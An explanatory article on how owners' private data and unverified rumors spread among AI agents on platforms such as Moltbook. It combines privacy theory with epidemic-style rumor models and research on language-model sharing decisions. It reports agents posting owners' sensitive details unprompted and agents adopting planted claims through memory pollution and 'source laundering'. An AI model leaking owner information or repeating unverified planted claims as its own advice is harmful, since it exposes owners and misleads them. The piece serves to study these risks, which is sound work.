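# How Private Information and Rumors Spread Among Interacting AI Agents

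## What leaks and rumors are when the speakers are AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads text, decides what to do next and acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a file system. Many agents work for one owner, a person or organisation whose data they can read. Since early 2026, large numbers of these agents have also been exchanging messages on public websites, and the agent that posts there is often the same one that sorts its owner's email.

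A leak occurs when agents pass private information about an owner to a recipient or into a setting for which the owner never meant it. A rumor is an unverified claim, true or false, that passes from agent to agent. Both can result from the ordinary way the software handles text, without a malicious agent or anything like an urge to gossip.

### How text gets into an agent and out again

A language model keeps no record of its own between calls. It works from its context, the text that the surrounding software assembles and sends to it each time. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program, assembles this context. OpenClaw first loads files containing instructions, a persona, notes about the owner, long-term memory and a list of background tasks,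 then adds the conversation so far. The model either answers or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, OpenClaw carries it out and appends the result, and the model reads the whole context again. The owner's spreadsheet and a stranger's forum post both enter the context as tool results.

Owners supply more of this text than they may realise. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the routes: the configuration files an owner writes, the topics and feedback in everyday chats, the tasks an owner delegates, and any documents or notes on a computer the agent can access. An agent may therefore have a lot of information that its owner never deliberately gave it.

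Agents with persistent memory can keep some information by storing notes and reading them again in later sessions. In OpenClaw, these notes are plain text files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* distinguishes daily notes from MEMORY.md, a file of durable facts that loads at the start of a session. When a conversation grows too long for the context, OpenClaw condenses the older turns into a summary. Just before that, it runs a silent turn that prompts the agent to save whatever seems important, even if the owner hasn't asked it to. A saved fact may resurface weeks later or not at all, since *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that memory across sessions was "fairly unreliable" in experiments with an early version of OpenClaw.

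An agent's output has no separate channel for private material. The model writes a forum post from the same context in which it reads the owner's files, and an instruction to "keep this confidential" is only more text for it to take into account. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected the software and concluded that what agents post depends mainly on what their context holds at that moment.

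### One appointment, three agents

In an invented example, Ruth's calendar has an entry for Tuesday at 9:40, "oncology clinic". Her agent scans the calendar every two hours and writes in its daily notes that Ruth will be at the oncology clinic on Tuesday and won't take calls before noon. Nothing is wrong yet, because Ruth gave the agent her calendar for tasks like this.

That evening the agent visits a forum for agents and finds a thread on protecting an owner's time. It posts that its owner has an oncology appointment on Tuesday, so it has blocked out her whole morning. The post leaks her medical information, though nobody attacked the agent or asked it for a medical detail. The appointment was in the agent's context, and mentioning it made the advice more concrete.

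A second agent, working for someone Ruth has never met, reads the post and saves the tip in its own memory, along with the example about Ruth. Two days later a third agent asks how to plan around medical appointments, and the second agent answers with Ruth's case. That answer is a relay, which means an agent passes on information it received from another agent. Ruth's agent leaked the information but did not relay it, because it got the information from her calendar. The second agent's answer is also a further leak, because the third agent shouldn't know about the clinic either. If Ruth deletes the original post now, the second agent still has its copy in memory.

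The post counts as a leak and the calendar note does not, even though both moved the same fact. The usual explanation in this research is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is respected when information flows as the norms of its original setting allow. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) build their tests of agents on this theory in *Got a Secret?* and stress that it concerns whether a flow is appropriate, not merely whether information stays secret. A flow has five parts: a sender, a recipient, a subject (the person the information is about), a type of information, and a transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "only for scheduling". In the example, the subject is always Ruth and the type is always health information, while the other three parts change.

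| Step | Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar to memory | Ruth | Her agent | For managing her day | Proper flow |
| Memory to forum | Her agent | Anyone who reads the forum | None that Ruth accepted | Leak |
| Forum to second memory | Her agent, through the post | Second agent | Open reading | The leaked fact gains a lasting copy |
| Second agent to third | Second agent | Third agent | None that Ruth accepted | Relay and further leak |

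A simple secrecy rule would do worse here. If Ruth's agent writes to the clinic to move her appointment, it discloses health information, but that is what she wants it to do. It can also tell her manager's agent that she is unavailable until noon on Tuesday, but adding the word "oncology" to that message would make it a leak.

Contextual integrity is hard to apply here because someone has to specify the norms, and a forum where AI agents talk publicly about the people they work for has had little time to develop any. In practice, researchers define categories of sensitive information and use a language model to detect or judge disclosures. Any leak rate therefore depends partly on what the model classifies as a sensitive disclosure. This includes the finding by Luo and colleagues that 34.6% of the agents they studied had revealed sensitive information about their owners.

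### Where a rumor differs

A leak, as the term is used here, reveals true information, and it harms the person it concerns once the wrong reader has it. A rumor does harm when recipients believe it, so a false rumor that they all ignore only adds clutter.

Leaks and rumors can each give rise to the other. Suppose the second agent, short of space in its notes, shortens the example to "Ruth is being treated for cancer". That wasn't in the calendar, and she may have gone for a routine check or driven her father there. Agents further down the chain can't look at the calendar, so the leak now spreads as a rumor too.

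Most rumors contain no secret. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an email, apparently from a coworker, that recommends a particular version of some software. The agent reads it while running a check in the background. Days later, the owner, who never saw the email, asks the agent to deploy the software, and the agent picks that version. This is adoption, the point at which an agent treats a received claim as true or repeats it. Exposure, which comes before adoption, is the number of times an agent has encountered a piece of content, or the number of contacts it came from.

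In that example, the agent received the claim with a sender's name attached and repeated it as its own advice. Zhang and colleagues call this loss of origin "source laundering". It helps a rumor because the owner can no longer trace the claim to its sender. The harm to a private fact is different. Once the second agent has stored Ruth's appointment as a handy example, nothing in the note records that the appointment was confidential.

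Leaks and rumors therefore need different remedies. Checking the facts can stop a rumor, but confirming a leaked diagnosis makes matters worse for the patient. Restricting what an agent may read about its owner can prevent a leak but does nothing about a false claim that is already public.

Still, a leak and a rumor each need a source, a channel and a decision to pass the item on, where "decision" means only that the model produced a message containing it. Because they share this structure, researchers can describe both with the vocabulary of networks and with equations first written for spread among people. Each agent is a node, and a link joins two nodes if one can read or message the other. The pattern of links is the topology. An agent's degree is the number of contacts it has, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above the average. Ruth's appointment moved along a chain of three nodes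 and two links. If the second agent had been a hub with five hundred readers, its one relay could have reached all of them.

On real platforms it is less obvious who the hubs are. Priyanshu and colleagues, summarising earlier studies of the agent forum Moltbook, describe sparse networks dominated by hubs. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that influence there was transient and that no agent stayed a "supernode" for long. These findings can both be true if a few agents receive most of the attention at any given moment but those agents keep changing. Dube and colleagues found that the most active 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments, but this measures how much an agent writes, which may have little to do with how many others read it.

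### Task teams and open platforms

In a task team, a developer gives a few agents fixed roles, such as planner, researcher and reviewer, and decides who may message whom. Dube and colleagues describe talk between the agents as a by-product of the job. This setup is convenient for experiments because the topology is known and the software can log every message. An experimenter can give a secret to one agent and check at the end which others have it. The drawback is that the audience is small and closed, and its members share a common purpose.

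An open platform has no common task or fixed audience. Its agents have different owners and memories, and anyone may read what they post. Open platforms can also have far more agents than simulations. Li and colleagues compare the 25 agents of an early simulated town with roughly 65,000 on Chirper.ai, an earlier social network for agents, and some 2.6 million registered on Moltbook. A live platform has real owners with real secrets, but an observer can seldom establish which agent read what before it posted.

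Some researchers therefore build copies of live sites. Zhang and colleagues made an isolated replica of Moltbook because planting false claims on the live site would have exposed other people's agents to them, and the site's own traffic would have made the claims' effects hard to isolate. Priyanshu and colleagues ran 2,533 agents for 25 simulated days on a similar forum and gave each one an invented owner, so they knew in advance every fact an agent could leak. These simulations give researchers much of the control they have when studying a task team, but agents may not treat an invented owner's data as they would a real owner's.

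### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people can watch. Votes affect what agents see because feeds can rank posts by popularity as well as by date. Submolt moderators can also pin posts to keep them prominent.

Most agents on the site run on OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. OpenClaw runs on the owner's device, where it can manage files directly and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

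In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) described how agents joined Moltbook in its first days. The owner sent the agent a link to an instruction file. The agent followed the instructions, registered an account and returned a claim link, and the owner then posted on X (formerly Twitter) to prove ownership. That post publicly links the agent to a person, so anything the agent writes about "my human" can still be traced to its owner. Luo and colleagues found linked accounts for 17,745 of the 20,894 agents that had posted by February 2.

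After that, the agent comes back on a schedule. OpenClaw's heartbeat function wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, according to its documentation, and has it work through a checklist that might include the inbox and the calendar. Moltbook's instruction file has the agent add the forum to that list. Willison's copy of the file set the interval between visits at four hours or more, while the version that *Form Without Function* (2026) reproduces sets it at 30 minutes. On each visit the agent fetches a page of instructions from Moltbook's server and carries them out, which may mean reading the feed, commenting or writing a post. The instructions include "be the friend who shows up". Some behavior that looks sociable therefore comes from following these instructions, and whoever controls the server can change them for all the agents at once.

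By default the heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's own conversations, so Ruth's calendar and a stranger's post can be in the same context. Zhang and colleagues tested a January 2026 version that worked this way, and in July the documentation still listed the shared session as the default, with a separate one as an option. Dube and colleagues claim that individual agents have no lasting social memory and only react to their immediate input. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with a shared session and an agent that saves notes. It may well be true of many visits, since a post the agent doesn't save is lost when the session resets.

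By November 2026, OpenClaw's developers had changed its memory system to keep text from untrusted sources out of the automatic step that promotes notes to long-term memory, according to its documentation. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* also describes a command for forgetting what came from a chosen session, with the warning that this is not "a general erasure". These changes mostly address rumors. They do not stop an agent from posting its owner's information, and a command on Ruth's computer cannot delete the second agent's notes.

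Moltbook listed more than 1.6 million agents within about a week, but Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz had found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. Wiz's Gal Nagli added that nobody could verify whether a given post came from an agent or from a person posing as one, although the platform's documentation ruled out human authors. Later that February, Moltbook introduced a test meant to filter out humans. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, which had written over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

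Meta announced on March 10, 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. Within days the site had new terms of service. According to Digital Today, they make owners fully responsible for what their agents do and require owners to be at least 13. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, leaving OpenClaw to a foundation that released version 2.0 in August. Moltbook was still running under Meta late in the year, but much of the research on it uses data from its first weeks. Luo and colleagues analysed posts up to February 2, and Dube and colleagues analysed posts up to February 18, before the sale and the changes to OpenClaw's memory.

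## Mathematical models of rumor spread and what they assume

The first mathematical models of rumors borrowed from epidemiology, since someone who hears a rumor and repeats it resembles someone who catches an infection and passes it on. In *Epidemics and Rumours*, Daley and Kendall (1964) used this likeness but warned that, although the mathematical techniques carry over, even the qualitative results may differ. The results depend heavily on how spreading ends. Patients recover after a time regardless of what other people do, whereas people in Daley and Kendall's model stop repeating a rumor when they find that others already know it.

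### Ignorants, spreaders and stiflers

The model divides a closed population into three groups. Ignorants have not heard the rumor, spreaders know it and pass it on, and stiflers know it but no longer pass it on. The population is well mixed, so anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader. A spreader who meets a stifler becomes a stifler, and when two spreaders meet, both become stiflers. Maki and Thompson changed that last rule in a 1973 textbook. In their version, one person contacts another, as in a phone call, and when a spreader calls another spreader, only the caller becomes a stifler.

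In a large population both versions lead to the same equations, which Belen and Pearce (2004) set out in *Rumours with General Initial Conditions*. Let x, y and z be the shares of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers, and let each spreader make one contact per unit of time. Then:

dx/dt = −xy

dy/dt = xy − y(y + z)

dz/dt = y(y + z)

The term xy is the rate at which spreaders reach ignorants, and y(y + z) is the rate at which they meet someone who already knows. Since the three shares add up to 1, the middle equation simplifies to dy/dt = y(2x − 1). The number of spreaders therefore grows as long as more than half the population is ignorant, and shrinks after that.

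Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves dy/dx = 1/x − 2. At the start nearly everyone is ignorant, so x = 1 and y = 0, and integrating from there gives y = 2(1 − x) + ln x. At the peak, when x is one half, about 31% of the population is spreading the rumor. The rumor is over when y is back at 0. If r = 1 − x is the share that has heard it by then, the result is:

r = 1 − exp(−2r)

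One solution is r = 0, which describes a rumor that never started. The other is r ≈ 0.797, which means about 80% of the population hears the rumor. Belen and Pearce put the share that never hears it at 0.203188 and note that several later papers repeat a misprint, 0.238.

Zanette and Rozan (2026) reach the same number by counting contacts, which makes it easier to see where the 2 comes from. Under Maki and Thompson's rule, everyone who hears the rumor accounts for two contacts, the one in which they learned it and the one with someone who already knew it, after which they stopped spreading it. A population of N therefore makes about 2rN contacts, or 1.59 per person. Contacts are random, so the chance that a particular person receives none is exp(−2r). This must equal 1 − r, the share of people who never hear the rumor.

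The 80% figure depends on the model's exact rules. Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez (2010), in *Limit Theorems for a General Stochastic Rumour Model*, describe a mistaken simulation of Daley and Kendall's model by a writer named Hayes. Hayes used directed calls, as Maki and Thompson did, but made both spreaders stop when one called the other, which raised the share who never hear the rumor from 20% to 28%. In small groups, this share also varies by chance. Based on the variance that Lebensztayn and colleagues derive, it would typically differ from its average by about five percentage points among 100 individuals.

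The initial number of spreaders also matters. Belen and Pearce show that if nearly everyone starts as a spreader, 37% of the few ignorants still never hear the rumor. Almost every spreader's first contact is with someone who already knows it, so most give up after one try.

### Why the basic rumor has no threshold

The standard epidemic model is called SIR, after its three groups: susceptible, infected and recovered. Infection works like the telling of a rumor, at a rate β, but infected people recover on their own at a rate γ. The loss term y(y + z) becomes γy. The ratio β/γ is the reproduction number R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects while everyone else is still susceptible. The same steps as before give:

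r = 1 − exp(−R0 r)

The basic rumor thus reaches exactly as many people as an epidemic with R0 = 2. But an epidemic's R0 can take any positive value, and at 1 or below the only solution is r = 0. The right-hand side starts from zero with slope R0, so it can meet r a second time only if that slope is greater than 1. The epidemic threshold is therefore R0 = 1. A disease with R0 = 0.8 may infect a few people, but it dies out before it reaches a sizeable share of a large population.

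In the basic rumor model, the corresponding number cannot fall that low. Lebensztayn and colleagues allow for people who hear the rumor but never repeat it, and for spreaders who sometimes continue after a wasted contact. If q is the probability that a hearer becomes a spreader and α is the probability that a wasted contact stops a spreader, the number in the exponent is 1 + q/α, which is always above 1.

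| Number in the exponent | Share that hears | SIR epidemic | Rumor that would give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Almost none | R0 = 0.8 | None |
| 1.1 | 18% | R0 = 1.1 | One hearer in ten repeats it |
| 1.5 | 58% | R0 = 1.5 | Half of hearers repeat it |
| 2 | 80% | R0 = 2 | All repeat it and stop at the first wasted contact |
| 3 | 94% | R0 = 3 | All repeat it and stop after two wasted contacts on average |

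In the second row, nine out of ten hearers keep the rumor to themselves, yet it still reaches almost a fifth of the population. This happens because early spreaders rarely meet anyone who would stop them. While only one person in a thousand knows the rumor, a spreader makes about a thousand contacts on average before meeting someone who has already heard it. In effect, the reproduction number starts very high and falls only as more of the population hears the rumor.

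This changes if spreaders can also lose interest on their own. In *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008) let spreaders stop spontaneously at a rate δ, which they call forgetting, as well as through wasted contacts. If a spreader has k contacts and tells each at a rate λ, the rumor takes off only when λk is greater than δ, which is the same threshold as in the SIR model. The rate of stopping through wasted contacts doesn't affect the threshold because hardly anyone has heard the rumor early on, so spreaders stop almost entirely through forgetting.

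This probably explains why accounts of the subject seem to disagree. Cui and O'Hare (2026) write in *Rumour Spreading In Community Based Networks* that researchers have found a spreading threshold in rumor models. That is true of models with forgetting and of some networks, but not of the original well-mixed model. How rumors spread among AI agents depends heavily on why the agents stop repeating them. An agent that posts on a forum seldom learns whether its readers already knew a claim, and it may stop repeating the claim only because it has dropped out of the agent's context. If so, models with forgetting describe agents better, and weak rumors should die out by themselves.

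Assumptions about who contacts whom matter as much as assumptions about forgetting. *Critical Behavior of Stochastic Rumors on the One-Dimensional Integer Lattice* (Marić, Minić and Rodriguez, 2026) places Maki and Thompson's model on an infinite line, where each individual can contact only its two neighbors. There the rumor always dies out, however fast it spreads. If telling is ten times as fast as stifling, the rumor reaches 22 individuals on average. A spreader on the line always has one informed neighbor, the one it heard the rumor from, and sooner or later it contacts that neighbor instead of passing the rumor on. A task team that passes messages along a chain is closer to this model than to a well-mixed crowd. Most networks lie in between. Cui and O'Hare simulated rumors among traders who had many links inside their own firm and few outside it, and found that the network's topology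 had a small but real effect.

### One exposure or several

The equations so far describe averages over a whole population. To follow a rumor from one specific agent to the next, researchers mostly use one of two other rules.

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) describes the independent cascade model, which earlier work on marketing introduced. When a node adopts a claim, it gets one chance to pass it to each contact that hasn't, and succeeds with a fixed probability p. Kempe and colleagues point out that the result is the same if we toss a coin for each link beforehand, with probability p of heads, and call the links that come up heads "live". A node then adopts the claim if a path of live links connects it to the source.

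Threshold models date back to work by Schelling and Granovetter in the 1970s. *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (2015) defines Watts's version, in which each node has a threshold φ between 0 and 1 and adopts once the share of its contacts that have adopted reaches φ. Because φ is a share, each contact has less influence on a node with more contacts.

Researchers distinguish between simple and complex contagion. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* defines simple contagion as a process in which every contact carries the same, independent chance of infection, so one exposure can be enough. In complex contagion, the chance depends on reaching some critical number of exposures. A leaked fact generally spreads by simple contagion, in that an agent only has to read it once to know it. However, an agent might well need to meet a doubtful claim from several contacts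 before treating it as true.

The two rules can produce very different outcomes, even in a network of six agents. Suppose A, B and C can all message one another, as can D, E and F, and a single link between C and D joins the two groups. Agent A starts a rumor. Under the independent cascade rule, p is one half. Under the threshold rule, each agent adopts the rumor once at least half of its contacts have.

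| Agent | Contacts | Chance of adopting, independent cascade | Threshold of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | Source | Source |
| B | A, C | 5/8 | Adopts in step 1 (1 of 2 contacts) |
| C | A, B, D | 5/8 | Adopts in step 2 (2 of 3) |
| D | C, E, F | 5/16 | Never adopts (1 of 3) |
| E | D, F | 25/128 | Never adopts (0 of 2) |
| F | D, E | 25/128 | Never adopts (0 of 2) |

In the cascade, C can hear the rumor directly from A, with probability 1/2, or through B, with probability 1/4. Both routes fail with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so C hears it with probability 5/8. D can hear it only from C, so its chance is half of C's. E and F are connected to D in the same way that B and C are connected to A, so each has 5/8 of D's chance. Adding up the column and counting A itself, an average of about 2.95 agents know the rumor at the end.

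The threshold rule gives almost the same total, exactly three agents, but the first group always adopts the rumor and the second never does, because only one of D's three contacts has adopted it. With a threshold of one third, D would adopt the rumor, then E and F, so all six agents would have it. In the cascade, a small change in p only shifts the odds a little.

*Local cascades induced global contagion* explains that Watts called a node "vulnerable" if one adopting contact is enough to convert it, which happens when φ is no greater than 1 divided by its number of contacts. Every agent in the network is vulnerable at a threshold of one third, but D is not vulnerable at one half. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* reports that in large, sparse random networks, a single source can set off a large cascade only if φ is below 1/z, where z is the average number of contacts. With ten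 contacts each, agents would need a threshold below one tenth. Enough sources can start a cascade whatever φ is, which matters on a platform where one owner can register many accounts.

Tightly knit groups also tend to help complex contagion. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) reports that large cascades in Watts' model occur more easily on a clustered network, where an agent's contacts also know each other, than on an unclustered network with the same distribution of contacts per agent. Inside a cluster, an agent can hear the same claim from several contacts, whereas in simple contagion most of that repetition is wasted.

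A rumor can still spread widely when people must hear it more than once before repeating it. Zanette and Rozan study a version of the Maki-Thompson model in which an ignorant must hear the rumor several times before spreading it. When two hearings are necessary, about 63% of the population eventually adopts the rumor, according to their equations. Spreaders in this model keep talking until they meet someone who has already adopted the rumor, so they have plenty of time to tell the same person again.

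### Hubs and superspreaders

Real networks have hubs, which lower the threshold. Nekovee and colleagues show that when degrees vary, the rumor takes off once λ/δ passes the average degree divided by the average of the squared degree. Hubs raise the average of the squared degree much more than the average degree, so the threshold falls. If 1,000 agents have seven contacts each, the threshold is 7/49, or 0.14. If 990 of them have five contacts and ten have 205, the average is still seven, but the threshold drops to 0.016, about a ninth as high. Hubs have this effect because a rumor is more likely to reach them and they can then pass it to more agents.

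In scale-free networks, where a few nodes have extremely many links, the threshold shrinks toward zero as the network grows. Rumors can also spread faster in these networks. In one comparison by Nekovee and colleagues, where forgetting was the only thing slowing the spread, the rumor took nearly twice as long to reach half of a random network as half of a scale-free one.

When spreaders stop only because they contact nodes that already know the rumor, hubs still speed up the start but reduce the final reach. They soon run into informed contacts, become stiflers and then block the routes that pass through them. Hubs are therefore an obvious place to apply countermeasures, but how much they help a rumor spread depends on why its spreaders stop. In experiments by Kempe and colleagues, choosing the best-connected nodes as sources also did clearly worse than adding sources one at a time according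 to how many new nodes each would reach.

A hub is an agent with many contacts, while a superspreader is one that passes the rumor to many others. A superspreader may have only an ordinary number of contacts but spread the rumor widely because a moderator pinned its post. Epidemiologists model the number of people each spreader infects as a negative binomial distribution with mean R and variance R + R²/D, where the dispersion parameter D measures how unevenly infections are spread across spreaders. Spreaders are much alike when D is large, but when D is small, most infect nobody and a few infect a great many.

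This matters most at the start, when a rumor has only a few spreaders and can die out by chance. *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (Rovira, 2026) treats this phase as a branching process in which each spreader makes N contacts and converts each with probability p. The probability s that the rumor dies out is the smallest solution of s = (1 − p + ps)^N. With four contacts and p = 1/2, each spreader converts two others on average, and the rumor dies out only 9% of the time. If the number of conversions instead follows a negative binomial distribution with the same average but D = 0.1, 74% of spreaders convert nobody and 89% of rumors die out, while the other 11% grow explosively.

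(Rovira also derives a threshold, Np > 1. It counts the conversions in a single time step, and spreaders in that model can carry on for many steps, so it doesn't contradict the lack of a threshold in the basic model.)

An average reproduction number can therefore leave out most of what someone watching a platform would see. If posts on an agent forum spread like the second case, a researcher who follows twenty planted rumors may see nearly all of them die out and wrongly conclude that the forum is safe.

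### Where agents may break the assumptions

These models were written to describe people, and AI agents differ from people in ways that bear directly on the models' rules. The next section covers measurements of how language-model agents respond, but the equations alone indicate which differences would matter.

The independent cascade model assumes that whether a rumor crosses one link is independent of whether it crosses any other. Agents that run on the same language model may not meet this assumption. Suppose ten agents read a post and each has an even chance of repeating it. If they are independent, the chance that none repeats it is 1 in 1,024. If they are perfect copies in identical circumstances, that chance is 1 in 2, and the rest of the time all ten repeat it. The average is five in both cases. Shared responses have the same effect as superspreading, in that a hundred rumors could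 die out on a platform before the next one spreads everywhere. In threshold models, identical agents remove the variety of thresholds that might otherwise stop a cascade halfway. Real copies read different contexts and their output usually involves some randomness, so they would fall somewhere between these extremes.

The models also assume that a rumor stays the same each time it is retold. This is plainly wrong for people but fits agents better, at least when they quote rather than paraphrase, because they can copy text exactly. However, exact copying makes counts of exposures misleading. If five contacts paste the same sentence, a threshold rule counts five adopters, even though the agent has received the same piece of evidence five times.

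The equations also assume that contacts happen at random moments and in pairs, whereas Moltbook agents visit on a schedule and many of them read the same page. A regular schedule by itself mostly affects when a rumor arrives, since the final-size equation doesn't include time. Shared reading has more serious effects. An agent never sees a post that drops off the page between two of its visits, while a post at the top may turn a large part of the population into spreaders at once. In Belen and Pearce's equations, if half the population starts as spreaders, 30% of the other half never hears the rumor, compared with 20% of everyone else when it starts from a single source. That result holds only if the spreaders then continue in pairs and stop the first time they contact someone who already knows the rumor, which agents posting to a public page have no particular reason to do.

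The assumption about memory may be the hardest to fix. In the classic models, a stifler stays silent forever. An agent with persistent memory can go from stifler back to spreader when a saved claim resurfaces. If an agent's session resets without a saved note, it becomes an ignorant again and can hear the same rumor as if it were new. Marić and colleagues included this kind of forgetting in their model of rumor spread on a line. In that model, a rumor could survive indefinitely if it spread fast enough, because individuals who had forgotten it could be told again.

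Epidemiologists use a separate model, SIS, for infections that leave no immunity. *The SIS Competition Model for Conflicting Rumors* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) applies it to rumors whose spreaders fall silent but can start again if they hear the rumor again. When R0 is above 1, such a rumor never ends and settles at a level where a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is spreading it at any time, which is half the population when R0 is 2. The final number of agents reached is then no longer a meaningful measure, and researchers who stop an experiment after a few rounds cannot tell whether a rumor is dying out or has settled at a low level.

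## Do the models predict populations of language-model agents?

Any model of spread needs a rule for how likely someone is to repeat a claim they encounter. Researchers mostly have to infer this rule for people from records of who shared what, but they can measure it for an AI agent by describing a situation in a prompt and asking the language model for its decision hundreds of times. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured this rule for agents deciding whether to share a post. They then tested whether single agents' answers predicted what a thousand connected agents would do.

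### How one agent responds to its contacts

Baumann and Starnini prompted the agent to act as a social media user "that tries to maximize engagement". They showed it a post, told it that m of the k peers it follows support the post, and asked for a yes or no to resharing. The fraction of yes answers estimates f(m,k), the probability that an agent with k contacts shares the post when m of them have shared it. They asked 200 times for each combination of m and k, at 147 values of k from 1 to 155, for a total of about two million queries per post. The four posts were one-sentence political slogans, two about migration and one each about defunding the police and owning guns.

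As the number of contacts k grew, an agent needed more sharers among its contacts before it was more likely than not to share a post, but they made up a smaller fraction of its contacts. Watts's threshold model doesn't predict this, because it uses only the fraction m/k and so treats 2 sharers among 10 contacts the same as 20 among 100. With 2 of 10, the probability of sharing was at most 0.01 for every post, but with 20 of 100 it was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. A rule based only on the number of sharers fails too. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 6 or 7 of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18.

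It isn't clear that people do the same. Baumann and Starnini cite research on Skype, where users' thresholds, measured as fractions, didn't appear to depend on how many contacts they had. On Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any one message because their attention was divided among more messages.

The content of the post mattered most when an agent had few contacts. In the table, the tipping seed is the fraction of agents that must share a post at the start for it to reach half the network, calculated from f(m,k). Agents have five contacts on average in the random network and about six in the network with hubs.

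| Post | Probability of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Fraction needed for even odds, 20 contacts | Tipping seed, random network | Tipping seed, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.20 | 0.29 | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.02 | 0.34 | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.23 | 0.32 | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 0.82 | 0.28 | 5.8% | 4.4% |

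### From one agent to a cascade

To see how posts spread, Baumann and Starnini connected 1,000 agents, had a randomly chosen few share the post, and let the rest decide in rounds. An agent gets the question again each time another of its contacts shares, and once it has shared, it stays a sharer. Its chance of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore one minus the chance that it declined every time:

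F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] × [1 − f(2,k)] × … × [1 − f(m,k)]

Suppose an agent that has not yet shared the information does so with probability 0.1 at the first request, 0.3 at the second and 0.6 at the third. The probability that it has shared after three requests is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.75.

F goes into a mean-field theory, which replaces the particular neighbors of each agent with averages. The theory solves for u, the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that ends up sharing. If c is the share of agents that start out sharing, then:

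u = c + (1 − c) Σ w(k) A(k,u)

Here w(k) is the probability that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. A(k,u) is the probability that such an agent shares the post when each of its other k − 1 contacts does so with probability u. We calculate it by averaging F(m,k) over the likely values of m. To find u, we start with u = 0 on the right-hand side and repeat with each new value until u stops changing. When c is small, u usually settles at a low value. In denser networks, this low solution disappears once c passes a certain point, and u climbs to a much higher one. The post's final audience then jumps from a small minority to most of the network.

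A post can grow from a handful of sharers only if each new sharer converts, on average, more than one other agent without help. If every agent had three contacts, a new sharer of the gun post would have two left to convert and would convert 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 of them on average. For the police post, the figure would be 0.46. On the sparsest network that Baumann and Starnini tested, where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post's figure was 0.79, just below the threshold of one, and a seed of 1.6% of agents was enough to carry the post to about 73% of them. The reach of the other three posts only grew smoothly with the size of the seed.

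The theory came close to the full simulations, in which a language model made every decision. On the network with hubs, the theory predicted tipping seeds between 4.4% and 13.3%, and the simulations gave values between 5.6% and 14.7%. Baumann and Starnini point out that some of this agreement follows from the design. Each agent sees only the post, m and k, so f(m,k) completely describes its behavior. Even so, the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted, which is puzzling because the prompt was the same in both cases.

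The failures of simpler measurements are more informative. Baumann and Starnini treated the measured responses as functions of the fraction m/k, averaged them over all values of k, and gave every agent this average. In the network with hubs, only 11% of agents have ten or more contacts, but those agents have so many different degrees that they account for 94% of the average. Since hubs share at low fractions, averaging makes the typical agent far too willing to share, and the predicted tipping seed drops to 1% or less. Weighting each degree by how many agents have it reduces the error but doesn't remove it. For the gun post on the sparsest network, averaging instead underestimates the final audience by up to half the population, so no single correction factor can fix both cases.

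Predictions based on measuring one large group are even less accurate. If every agent responds to a given fraction of sharers the way an agent with 155 contacts would, all four posts take over every network from a seed of 0.5%. If agents respond to the number of sharers instead, the posts hardly spread beyond the seed.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) gives a more general account of when one average agent can stand in for a population. The answer depends mainly on what the agents see. If they all react to the same signal, such as a site-wide trending list, the error from using an average agent shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of agents N grows. If they see only their own community or their own contacts, the error may level off or even grow. Suppose agents share with a probability equal to the square of the fraction of sharers they see, and half of them see 20% while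 the other half see 80%. An average agent would see 50% and share with probability 0.25. The true average probability is 0.34, and adding more agents in the same proportions doesn't close the gap.

Itkin tested simulated economies, epidemics and social networks, but not rumors specifically. In one test, agents who each misperceived the economy in their own way decided whether to work, and the error stayed near 0.018 as the number of agents rose from 100 to 3,200. For Moltbook, this suggests that modeling one average agent would work better for a popularity-ranked feed that everyone reads than for conversations scattered across submolts.

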